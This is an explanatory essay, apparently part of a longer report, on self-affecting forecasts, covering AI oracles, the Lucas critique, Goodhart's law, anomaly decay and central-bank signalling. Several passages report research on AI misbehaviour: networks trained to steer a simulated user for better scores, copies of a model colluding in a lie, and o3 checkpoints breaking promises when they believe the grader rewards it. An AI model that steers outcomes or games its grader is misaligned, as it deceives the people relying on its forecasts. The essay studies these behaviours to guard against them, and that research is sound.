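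Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user. The training deliberately let the networks improve their scores by influencing the user's choice, and those trained without the zero-sum rule learned to do so. Their forecasts became more accurate for the actions the user took but less accurate overall, and the user ended up worse off than with networks trained under the rule. In a second experiment, Hudson retrained networks that had already learned to steer the user. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a network removed more of the steering than taking away the reward for it did.

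These were toy problems, and the proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that each cares only about its own score. Two copies of one model might share some other goal, such as keeping a particular option from being chosen, and could tell the same lie without either exposing the other. The method also needs someone who can choose between the options. In a bank run, thousands of depositors decide separately, and no one chooses how many withdraw.

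### Human forecasters

Pay and reputation distort human forecasts too, even when the forecasts don't affect the outcome. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum modelled economists whose employers value both accuracy and the publicity that comes from being right when others are wrong.

Suppose publicity works like a prize shared by the forecasters who turn out to be right, and ten forecasters all think there is a 60% chance of growth and a 40% chance of recession. If all ten predict growth, each expects 6% of the prize, while one who switched to recession would expect 40%. Once six predict growth and four predict recession, each expects 10% and none would gain by switching. The four predict recession even though they think growth is more likely.

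Laster and colleagues examined twenty years of forecasts of US economic growth. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster's, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. As the model predicted, they strayed further when their employers gained more from publicity, and those at independent forecasting firms, which gain the most, strayed furthest. Some forecasters may have sincerely disagreed with the average, but that would not easily explain this pattern.

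Reputation can also push forecasters towards the consensus. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen compared two theories in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). In the first, forecasters want clients to think they are well informed. If clients take forecasts at face value, forecasters move theirs towards what everyone already expects, since a wildly wrong forecast suggests poor information. If clients allow for this, the forecasts become vague instead. In the second theory, forecasters compete for a single prize and exaggerate their differences from one another.

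The second theory matters for Hudson's proposal. A forecaster rewarded according to the size of its lead has no reason to gamble. But if developers used the scores only to pick a winner, and the forecasters had different information, a forecaster could again gain by exaggerating.

The two papers on human forecasters are therefore good evidence that rewards can distort forecasts, but weaker evidence about steering, because neither studies forecasters who improve their records by changing the economy.

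### Does training create a reason to steer?

The calculations so far assume an oracle that chooses its forecasts to get the best score, but training may not produce one. If a model learns only from events that were over before it made its forecasts, its answers can't affect the outcomes used to score them. Developers can get similar protection if they keep forecasts of future events unread until the outcome is known, or build the counterfactual oracles described later. Training then never rewards the model for influencing outcomes, so on this view it has no incentive to try.

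People often object, plausibly, that a capable model could infer that its forecasts affect events even if it never saw this in training. Its training data probably describe bank runs and self-fulfilling prophecies, and it may predict that people will read its answers. But the ability to steer events wouldn't by itself give the model a reason to do so.

The dispute therefore depends on what the model learned to do. It might have learned to report what it expects to happen, or to report whatever will get the best score. Both give the same answers about events that are already settled, so the training scores can't show which one it learned. After release, the answers can differ. For the first company, a model that reports what it expects and allows for its own influence would announce 60%, while a model that reports whatever scores best would announce 100%.

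Steering can also arise without the model aiming at it, for example when engineers keep whichever learning method scores best. Hudson adds that competition could have the same effect if customers keep whichever oracle has the best record.

Careful training can remove the direct reward for influence, but whether this safeguard is enough depends on how often training produces models that pursue the score itself.

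### Experiments on reward-seeking

Researchers have begun to measure that tendency, which they call reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the behaviour that a grader marks highly becomes more common.

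The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to choose between finishing the task and keeping an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
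|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader when users or OpenAI's leadership preferred a different but equally harmless style, such as single rather than double quotation marks. Because the two copies differed only in the documents they learned from, this is good evidence that beliefs about the grader caused the change.

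The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Both findings could be correct, since models differ in their training, so one failed replication on Olmo 3 doesn't overturn the result for o3.

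Theoretical work may help explain such differences. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works on one kind of task is reinforced only on that kind, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all of them. If that is right, training an oracle on many kinds of questions could make it more likely to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test such arguments on real models.

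The o3 and Olmo experiments did not involve forecasts that could affect their own outcomes. Hudson's networks learned to steer only a simulated user, and only because the training rewarded it. No known experiment shows an AI moving a real market to improve its score. Researchers could test this more directly by training a model to forecast settled events, then telling it that investors will read its next forecast and how they will react. For the first company, the test would show whether the model announces 60% or something closer to 100%.

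## Why do models fitted to past behaviour fail once people act on them?

Forecasters usually have to learn from past data how people will react. But people may behave differently once someone acts on the forecasts, which makes the past data a poor guide. The American economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the models governments used to choose economic policies, and economists now call it the Lucas critique.

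### A trade-off that disappears when a government uses it

In the 1960s many economists thought that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Their main evidence was the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Suppose the true relation is

unemployment = 5% − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation).

Only surprise inflation matters here. If people have always expected 2% inflation, an economist who fits a line to past data will find that

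unemployment = 6% − ½ × inflation.

This line fits the past perfectly, and it implies that 5% inflation would bring 3.5% unemployment. A government that aims for 5% inflation gets 3.5% unemployment only until people come to expect 5% inflation.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment on the fitted line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
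| At first | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Once people adjust | 5% | 5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| If inflation then returns to 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 6.5% |

The government ends up with higher inflation and no fewer people out of work, and reversing the policy raises unemployment for a while.

Making inflation erratic, so that it keeps surprising people, doesn't preserve the trade-off either. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), models sellers who can see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their own price rises, they have to guess how much of the rise reflects real demand for their product. Their response to a surprise is proportional to

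τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general level and σ² how unpredictable the general level is. If the two are equal, the fraction is a half. If erratic policy triples σ², it falls to a quarter, and a surprise of the same size has only half its former effect.

A policy can also work better than past data suggest. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming firms expected it to be permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon will hurry to invest while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a one-year credit, after an average of five years without one, could raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. The increase would be somewhat smaller if firms take time to adjust.

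### What Lucas concluded about fitted models

Lucas accepted that the models of the day were good at short-term forecasting. He argued that this success was no evidence that they could compare policies, and that such comparisons were invalid, because the models were fitted to decisions people had made under the old policy.

Lucas thought economists should instead estimate how people's behaviour changes with the policy. They can do this only when people understand the policy, because an outsider can't predict how people will react to a rule they are still guessing at. A government that wants to predict how citizens will respond therefore has to tell them what it plans to do.

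Perdomo sees the critique as the same problem as forecasting events that the forecast itself affects. One difference is that people react to the inflation that the forecast led the government to create, so the 3.5% forecast would fail even if the government's economist kept it secret.

### How large are the shifts?

Christopher Sims replied in 1982 that governments rarely switch permanently from one rule to another. People know that policy varies and roughly how much, so an ordinary change in interest rates is familiar to them. If so, past data remain a good guide to its effects. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha later made a similar argument about policy changes so modest that the public would take a long time to notice them. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relies on this argument, but only for small departures from usual policy over a fairly short period.

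In the Phillips curve example, people might not notice if inflation rose from 2% to 2.2%, but they would notice 5%. Lucas had already objected to relying on slow reactions. Some policies, such as an openly temporary tax, change behaviour at once, and a slow reaction still causes losses that the government should count.

Economists have tested how much this matters by studying what happened after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed how it conducted monetary policy. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, fitted several small models to data from 1966 to 1979 and checked how well they predicted the next 18 years. One model extended past patterns, the approach Lucas had criticised. Others followed his advice and modelled people's expectations explicitly.

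The old-fashioned model did better. After 1979, its inflation predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation, compared with 0.64 for the better of the two models with explicit expectations. Estrella and Fuhrer also tested whether the models' equations had changed at the known dates of policy changes, and found changes in the other models but no sign of any in the old-fashioned one. However, when they used the data to estimate the date of the break, the old-fashioned model failed as well. The predictions were also for only one quarter ahead and used the latest figures each time, so they tested the short-term forecasting that Lucas had already accepted.

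In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) examined whether the problem would be noticeable in an economy where it was certain to exist. He simulated economies in which people looked ahead and understood the central bank's rule. The bank followed one rule for 30 years and another for the next 30, and the two differed much as the Federal Reserve's policies did before and after about 1980. He then fitted a model that ignored expectations and tested whether its equations had changed with the rule.

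The test would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time if nothing had changed. In the typical case it detected the real change only 6% of the time, and never more than 16%. When Rudebusch made the economy much more sensitive to interest rates, the highest detection rate was 45%.

The test may have been too weak. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, point out that a new policy can change the size of the economy's random fluctuations, which shrank in the United States in the 1980s. The usual tests assume that this size stays constant, so they miss other changes. After correcting for this, Lubik and Surico found that the critique mattered in both simulated and actual US data. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) notes that Jesper Lindé had also found in 2001 that a related test often misses the effect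 in small samples.

A test that detects no change is therefore weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same. But Rudebusch also found that the fitted equations barely changed, which a weak test would not explain. A model that ignores expectations may still forecast fairly well for policy changes of the size the United States has seen. None of these studies could test a policy far outside past experience, and Rudebusch warns against using a model that ignores expectations to evaluate such a policy.

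### Goodhart's law

People often confuse the Lucas critique with Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Lucas explains such a collapse by changes in people's expectations, but there are other possible causes. People can manipulate the measure. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who exaggerates her symptoms because she knows a hospital gives extra care to patients with a high risk score. The score then becomes a worse guide to who is ill. A regularity can also disappear because a policy succeeds. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro showed in 2019 that if a central bank offsets most changes in demand before they affect inflation, the Phillips curve will be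 hard to see in the data even if it still exists.

An oracle that makes events more predictable to improve its Brier score illustrates Goodhart's law, because the score no longer measures honesty. The Lucas critique applies even to a perfectly honest oracle if it learned from the behaviour of people who were not yet reacting to its forecasts.

### Stock-market predictions that weakened after publication

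Finance is an unusually good place to measure how much a prediction weakens when people act on it. Researchers have published many characteristics that predict which shares will outperform, such as a company's size or its recent returns. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff collected 97 of these predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they calculated the monthly profit from buying the 20% of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the 20% with the lowest.

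| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.58% | – |
| After those years but before publication | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.26% | 58% |

The estimated falls allow for differences between predictors, so they don't exactly match the raw averages.

Comparing the three periods helps to separate three explanations for a predictor's original profit. If the profit was a fluke found by searching through enough data, it should vanish as soon as the original data end. If it was a reward for taking extra risk, it should survive publication, because investors would still want to be paid for the risk. If it came from investors' mistakes, it should shrink after publication, as traders learn of the mistakes and exploit them.

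Flukes can explain at most the 26% fall before publication, because traders who read early drafts may have caused some of it. The remaining 32 percentage points are therefore a cautious estimate of the effect of publication. Other evidence suggests that traders were responding. Trading in the relevant shares rose after publication, as did bets against the shares with poor predicted returns. Profits held up better where the shares were risky or expensive to trade. They did not disappear, probably because trading on the predictions has costs.

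These predictions were self-defeating, and the figures give a rough idea of what a correct public forecast would have been. Without publication, the average return would have been about 0.43% a month. Publishing a figure of 0.58% cut it by a further 0.19 points. If the cut is proportional to the published figure, then

R(p) = 0.43 − 0.32p,

and the fixed point is about 0.33% a month. A researcher who wanted the published figure to remain true would have had to report little more than half of what the data showed.

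The exact sizes of the two falls are uncertain. McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, put them at about 10% and 35%. Researchers also disagree about how many predictors were flukes. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang reported in 2020 that 65% of 452 published patterns failed a standard test once they gave tiny companies less weight. But in 2023 Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen found that most predictors could be replicated and worked in new data from 93 countries.

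The most direct challenge comes from *Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2017), which studied 231 predictors in 39 stock markets and found that returns reliably declined after publication only in the United States. If publication alone were enough, returns should have fallen elsewhere too, since traders everywhere can read the same journals. One possible explanation is that trading on the predictors costs more in other markets, so too few people can afford to act on a published forecast to weaken it.

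### What a back-test can't show

Developers often evaluate a forecasting model with a back-test, in which the model forecasts past events using only earlier data. Nobody living through those events could have read the forecasts, so a back-test measures how accurate the model's forecasts would be if they were kept private, even when its developers plan to publish them.

Researchers usually test a model on data they did not use to train it. This guards against flukes, so it would have revealed much of the 26% fall in McLean and Pontiff's study. It would not have revealed the further fall after publication, because the traders in the held-out data had not read the research either. A live trial with a few hundred users has the same weakness, since they are too few to move a market.

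Suppose an AI forecasts failures among banks like the one in the first example, and a share w of depositors follow its forecasts. A bank's chance of failure is then

R(p) = 10% + 0.6wp.

In the back-test w is zero, so a forecast of 10% is exactly right. After release, w rises by 25 percentage points a year until everyone follows the forecasts. The developers retrain the model every year, so it forecasts the previous year's failure rate. In the sixth year the government insures all deposits, and depositors stop reacting to the forecasts.

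| Year | Depositors who react | Forecast | Banks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 11.5% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 13.5% | 16.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 16.1% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| 6 (deposits insured) | 0% | 21.8% | 10.0% |

For five years the forecasts are off by at most four percentage points, but in the sixth year the error is almost 12 points. Without the new policy, retraining would soon have converged on the correct forecast of 25%.

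The model would also have been a poor guide to whether to insure deposits. Its latest data suggest that about 22% of banks will fail, which makes insurance look very expensive. But insurance would stop the runs, so the government would have to pay out for only 10% of banks. Retraining the model more often would not help, because no data from before the policy show how insured depositors behave.

Lucas described the same habit among forecasters in the 1970s. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often and adjusted them whenever recent forecasts had all been too high or all too low. Lucas thought this was sensible for short-term forecasting, because it let the models track changes in behaviour that the equations did not explain. But a model can make only small errors from one quarter to the next and still give worthless predictions about a new policy.

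Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point about machine learning. Data collected while one model is in use do not generally show how well a different model would do, because people might react to it differently. Adding a more detailed simulation of how events unfold over time does not solve this by itself. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, points out that the models Lucas criticised already simulated events over time, but a new policy could invalidate the data behind them.

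### Predicting the effect of something new

To predict the effect of deposit insurance, the AI would need to know why banks fail, with separate estimates of the risk of failure without any forecast, the share of depositors who follow its forecasts, and how much their withdrawals add to the risk. It could then work out that the failure rate was heading for 25%, and that insurance would cut it to 10%.

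Developers can't get these estimates from failure rates alone, just as they can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster foresaw events or influenced them. Varying the forecasts at random would help, but a small experiment might mislead the developers, because a depositor who receives a private warning has less reason to run than one who knows that everybody has received it.

Economists can sometimes estimate the effects of a new rule by combining the effects of past surprises to reproduce the path the rule would create. Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed in 2023 that this works for monetary policy if people care only about where they expect interest rates to go, not why. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) stresses that this condition is an assumption, and that it becomes doubtful when people can see that the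 policy has changed. For an oracle, the equivalent assumption is that people react only to the number it announces. That would fail if they reacted more strongly after learning that everyone else now consults it.

Some reactions never appear in the data. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* discusses John Cochrane's argument that part of a central bank's policy is how it would respond to events that the policy prevents. Because those events don't happen, past data can't test claims about how the bank would respond. Similarly, past data can't test claims about how people would react to forecasts that an oracle decides not to publish.

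Language models are trained on many accounts of how people reacted to past policies, so they might do better than a model fitted only to numbers. Researchers have barely begun to test this. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (2026) uses a language model to compare successive monetary-policy documents and identify the dates when policy changed substantially, then checks each date against financial data. With this method, a forecaster could learn sooner that an old pattern may no longer hold, but the method doesn't predict what will replace it.

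*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) comes closer by proposing to train language models to choose policies in simulated economies of the kind economists built in response to Lucas. It reports checks on the simulators, but its tables for the main policy experiments are still empty. Even good results would show only that a language model can learn how simulated people react. Whether those reactions match real people's depends on the simulator's equations, and Estrella and Fuhrer found that equations of this type could be less stable than the ones they were meant to replace.

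## Can a trusted forecast crowd out what people know themselves?

Forecasters learn a great deal from share prices, orders and polls, which reflect knowledge that no single forecaster has. But a trusted public forecast gives people a reason to act on it instead of on what they know themselves. When they do, their knowledge no longer shows up in prices, orders and polls. This can happen even if everyone is rational and the forecast is honest.

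### Why people rely too much on a public forecast

After their 1998 work on currency attacks, Morris and Shin studied people who want to be right but also want to match one another. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), they compare this to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win a prize by picking the faces that other readers pick. Similarly, investors care how fast a company's profits will grow, but they also care what other investors think, because they will one day sell their shares to those investors.

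Let r be the weight that an investor puts on matching the others, and 1 − r the weight on being right. She sees a public forecast and has an estimate of her own, each with an independent random error. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Call the forecast's precision α and that of her own estimate β. If she cared only about being right, she would give the forecast its share of the information, α/(α + β). In the model's only equilibrium she gives it

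α / (α + β(1 − r)),

which is larger whenever r is above zero.

Suppose a forecast has a typical error of one percentage point (α = 1), private estimates have a typical error of half a point (β = 4), and r = ¾. The forecast provides 20% of the information but gets 50% of the weight in investors' valuations. If the forecast for profit growth is 2% and an investor's own research points to 4%, her best estimate is 3.6%, but she values the company as if growth would be 3%.

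She has good reason to do so. Since she thinks growth will be about 3.6%, she expects the other investors' research to average 3.6% too. But they have also read the forecast, so she expects their best estimates to average 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3.6, or 3.28%. By the same reasoning, she expects them to predict an average estimate of about 3.02%, and each further round of guessing brings the figure closer to the forecast of 2%. The forecast is the only information all the investors know they share, so it dominates their guesses about each other's guesses.

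Morris and Shin find that people who want to differ from one another, like the hermits in Palacio-Vera's model, have the opposite bias and give their private information too much weight. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, show more generally that a desire to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and their combined actions more volatile.

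### When a more precise forecast does harm

Morris and Shin measure welfare by accuracy alone, because in their model one investor's gain from matching the others is another's loss. If investors give the forecast a weight of w, their average squared error is w²/α + (1 − w)²/β. Substituting the equilibrium weight gives

[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]².

Differentiating this with respect to α shows that a slightly more precise forecast makes investors less accurate when

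α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β.

The forecast improves, but investors shift towards it and away from their own better estimates. The condition can hold only if r is above ½, so that investors care more about matching each other than about being right. The next table keeps r at ¾ and β at 4.

| Forecast's precision, relative to an investor's own | Share of the information | Weight it gets | Average squared error |
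|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0% | 0% | 0.250 |
| 1/16 | 6% | 20% | 0.320 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 0.333 |
| 1/4 | 20% | 50% | 0.313 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 0.250 |
| Equal | 50% | 80% | 0.170 |

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that extra precision does harm only in special cases, although many readers had taken the result as an argument for central banks to say less. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of one eighth, at r = ¾, so extra precision can do harm only if the forecast is less than one eighth as precise as each person's own information. At r = ⅝ or ⅞, the forecast would have to be less than about one eleventh as precise.

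The threshold is higher if the alternative is no forecast at all. A forecast is then harmful when α is below (2r − 1)β, which at r = ¾ is half the precision of a private estimate. A forecast at least as precise as people's own information is therefore always better than none. Svensson thought central banks easily met that standard because they spend far more on analysing the economy than any private firm does. He also cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

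Official statistics can be much noisier than central banks' forecasts. Morris and Shin report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were making markets too volatile. The result also depends on what counts as welfare. In 2005 Michael Woodford changed the model so that society benefits when people match each other's actions, as it would if they were choosing a common standard. In that version, more precise public information always helps.

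### When the forecaster shares everyone's mistake

In a reply with the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but questioned the assumption that the errors are independent. A forecaster may believe the same mistaken conventional wisdom as everyone else.

In their example, r is ½ and two people each have an estimate that contains a mistake they share and an error of their own. The central bank has one source free of the shared mistake and another that contains double that mistake. Combining the two sources halves the variance of the bank's error. Yet people's average squared error is 0.389 if the bank publishes this combined estimate, compared with 0.347 if it publishes the first source alone and 0.5 if it publishes nothing. The less accurate forecast is more useful because its errors differ from the ones people are already making.

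Svensson argued that the mistake should be only as strong in the tainted source as in people's own estimates, as it would be if the bank averaged them. With that change, the combined forecast cuts the error to 0.2 and is clearly the better one to publish. The disagreement is therefore about how much a forecaster's errors overlap with its audience's. An AI oracle that learned from the same articles as its users could share many of their mistakes, so a high accuracy score would overstate how much it adds to what they know.

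In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) found that the case against publishing is considerably stronger if the central bank also acts on its information. A bank that can adjust policy itself has less need to tell investors everything it knows.

### What people do in the laboratory

People might not follow the chain of guesses about guesses as far as the model assumes. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, tested this with 288 participants, most of them students in Strasbourg. A computer paired them at random and drew a hidden number between 50 and 450. Each participant saw one private hint and one shared with their partner, both within 10 of the number. They then chose a number and earned more the closer it was to the hidden number, to their partner's choice, or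 to both.

When only the hidden number mattered, participants weighted the two hints equally, which was correct because the hints were equally precise. When matching also mattered, they gave the public hint more weight, but less than the equilibrium weight of 1/(2 − r). Their choices were closer to what Cornand and Heinemann call level-2 reasoning, in which a player assumes her partner will choose the best estimate of the hidden number, and responds to that. With r = ½, the public hint gets 67% of the weight in equilibrium and 62.5% under level-2 reasoning. Even when only matching paid, participants gave their private hints some weight, although a pair could have matched perfectly by both choosing the public hint.

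This shallower reasoning makes a public forecast safer. Cornand and Heinemann prove that in Morris and Shin's model a more precise forecast always helps people who reason at level 2. In the investor example, such people would give the 2% forecast a weight of 32% instead of 50%. Their average squared error would be about 0.22, compared with 0.25 without a forecast. Professional traders, or AI agents trading on their behalf, might reason further ahead than students in a laboratory, which would bring back some of the harm.

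Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Cornand and Heinemann cite a 2009 study by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini of companies with several lenders. Making information about a company public led on average to more defaults and a lasting fall in its debt, which suggests that lenders react to what other lenders can see. Lustenberger and Rossi (2018), in *More Frequent Central Bank Communication Worsens Financial and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, report that private forecasts often became less accurate as central banks communicated more. This could happen if forecasters neglected their own research, but Lustenberger and Rossi suggest that too many officials may have been speaking at once. Central banks may also talk more when the economy is unusually hard to predict.

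### An oracle more accurate than its users

Svensson's reply is reassuring about an oracle that is much better informed than any of its users. Suppose its typical error is about 0.12 points, a quarter of an investor's 0.5, which makes it 16 times as precise. With r still at ¾, investors give it 98.5% of the weight, when its precision justifies only 94%. The extra weight does little harm to their accuracy. Their average squared error falls from 0.25 without the oracle to 0.0152 with it, and the best possible weighting would lower it only to 0.0147.

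But an oracle that is more accurate than each user may be less accurate than the average of all their estimates. If 1,000 investors have independent errors of about half a point, the errors mostly cancel, and their average estimate is typically off by less than 0.02 points. Once the oracle publishes, nearly everyone copies its forecast, so they all share its error and averaging no longer helps. Each investor's error is now about a quarter as large, but the error in the average, which determines the share price, is about eight times larger.

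This calculation overstates the accuracy of the investors' combined research. As Morris and Shin note, people's private information usually has sources in common, so their errors don't fully cancel. If the investors' research shares an error larger than the oracle's, the oracle improves the share price as well. Whether it does more good than harm therefore depends on how varied people's own knowledge is, and on whether the individual decisions or their total matters more. A patient asking about her own treatment mainly needs an accurate answer, but when many companies are deciding whether to build power stations, the total number built could be closer to what is needed if their errors differ than if they all make the same one.

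The loss can grow over time if knowledge is expensive to gather. An investor who gives her own research 1.5% of the weight has little reason to pay for it. Morris and Shin expect people to gather less private information when a public signal reduces its role, and the average would then add less to the oracle's information.

### A central bank that hears its own echo

Central banks try to influence market prices and use those prices to learn about the economy. In 1994 the economist Paul Samuelson compared a central bank to a monkey that sees itself in a mirror and reacts to its own reflection. Morris, Shin and Tong warned that the better a bank becomes at shaping the market's beliefs, the more it will see "merely its own reflection".

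Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, turned this into a model. Traders have private information about the economy and also hear a popular story about it, which may be wrong. They mostly want to guess what the central bank will do. The bank announces that it will give a weight of λ to the traders' average view and 1 − λ to its own survey. If traders care only about matching the bank, and their private information is twice as precise as the story, they give that information a weight of

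2(1 − λ) / (1 + 2(1 − λ)).

So the more the bank relies on them, the less their private information matters. In the table, the bank's survey is as precise as the story.

| Bank's weight on the market | Traders' weight on their own information | Bank's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.31 |
| 63% | 42% | 0.27 |
| 90% | 17% | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

The best weight is 63%, but a bank that ignored its own influence would choose 90%. It would see from past data that traders gave their own information a weight of two thirds, and conclude that relying on them would cut its average squared error to 0.1. But in another case of the Lucas critique, traders would pay less attention to their own information once the bank announced the policy, and its error would be almost six times as large as it expected.

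Shin gave a possible real example in a November 2017 speech, *Can central banks talk too much?* In an inflation swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be, so economists often read the fixed rate as the market's inflation forecast. Shin noted that this rate had begun to move in lockstep with bond yields, especially after 2014. If traders know that a central bank watches the swap rate, they will expect easier policy when it falls and will buy bonds, which pushes yields down before the bank has done anything. But the pattern does not prove that the bank was seeing its own influence in market prices. Morris and Shin acknowledge that low yields may also have drawn investors to the fixed payments from swaps, which would link the two rates even if traders were not trying to anticipate the bank.

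### An oracle that reads its own forecasts

An AI oracle would face the same problem if the prices, articles and polls it learned from already reflected AI forecasts. In the first investor example, an oracle forecasts 2%, the investors' research averages 4%, and the share price implies 3% because investors give each source half the weight. If the oracle treats the price as independent evidence and averages it with its own forecast, its next forecast will be 2.5%. If the weight investors give its forecasts is known, the oracle can remove its own influence from the price and calculate the 4% average of their research.

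Morris and Shin find that a central bank could make a similar correction by giving the popular story a negative weight, but they don't think this is a relevant option for policy. The correction also becomes more sensitive to disturbances in the price as users trust the oracle more. Suppose the more accurate oracle forecasts 3.8% when its users' own research averages 4%. The users give that research only 1.5% of the weight, so the price implies 3.803%. An unrelated disturbance of 0.01 points in the price would then change the oracle's estimate of the research average by 0.65 points.

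Articles are harder to correct for than prices, because writers may repeat an AI forecast without saying where they got it. If an oracle reads ten articles that all repeat its own forecast and treats them as independent estimates of equal quality, it will underestimate its typical error by more than two-thirds. Forecasts from other AI systems trained on much the same text could also make it overconfident, even if none of the systems copied another.

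How an oracle should use a poll depends on what the pollster asked. If voters switch candidates after seeing a forecast, a poll of how people intend to vote picks up a real change, because those people will vote. If pollsters ask experts who will win, and the experts have looked up the AI forecast, their answers repeat that forecast. An oracle should take account of the first poll and discount the second, even though both would appear to support its forecast.

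An oracle that had all of its users' information would not need to learn from them. Morris and Shin (2005) likewise pointed out that an omniscient central bank would only have to tell the market what it knew. An oracle can't easily measure how close it is to having all that information, because once users follow its forecasts, their actions will seem to agree with the forecasts whether or not their own information supports them.

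### When officials act on the forecast

A forecast can also lose its information because officials respond to it. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, and Michael Woodford examined this problem in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). They considered a central bank that sets policy by looking at private forecasts of inflation.

In a simplified version, let s be what inflation would be if officials did nothing. They aim for 2%, and for each point by which the forecast p exceeds 2%, they lower inflation by k points, so that

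inflation = s − k(p − 2%).

A forecaster who knows s and allows for this response will announce 2% + (s − 2%)/(1 + k).

| Strength of response, k | Correct forecast if s is 5% | Correct forecast if s is 1% | Effect on inflation of a 0.1-point forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | none |
| 1 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.1 points |
| 9 | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9 points |
| 99 | 2.03% | 1.99% | 9.9 points |

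The harder officials try to hit the target, the less the correct forecast varies and the more damage a small error does. If they always did whatever was needed to reach 2%, 2% would be the only forecast that could be correct. But a forecast of 2% wouldn't tell them whether inflation would otherwise be 5% or 1%, so they wouldn't know what to do, and inflation would miss the target. Bernanke and Woodford show that strictly targeting private forecasts is typically inconsistent with any rational expectations equilibrium, while looser rules based on forecasts tend to allow many equilibria. The two conclude that private forecasts may be useful but that a central bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

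Officials who relied on an AI oracle would face the same difficulty. They need to know s, not what inflation will be after they have acted. They could ask for a forecast of inflation if they do nothing, but if they always act, they can never check that forecast against what happens.

Market prices can mislead bank supervisors for a related reason. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies officials, company directors and others who look at a share price to decide whether to intervene. US supervisors already make substantial use of market prices, and some economists have proposed that banks regularly issue a special kind of debt, partly so supervisors can watch its price.

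Suppose supervisors want to rescue a bank only if its shares would otherwise be worth less than $50, and a rescue would add $20 to their value. Traders know the bank's condition and expect supervisors to act correctly. A price of $60 could then mean that the shares are worth $60 without a rescue, or that they are worth $40 and traders expect one. If supervisors took the price as a sign of health and did nothing, the bank in the second case would not get the rescue that traders expected.

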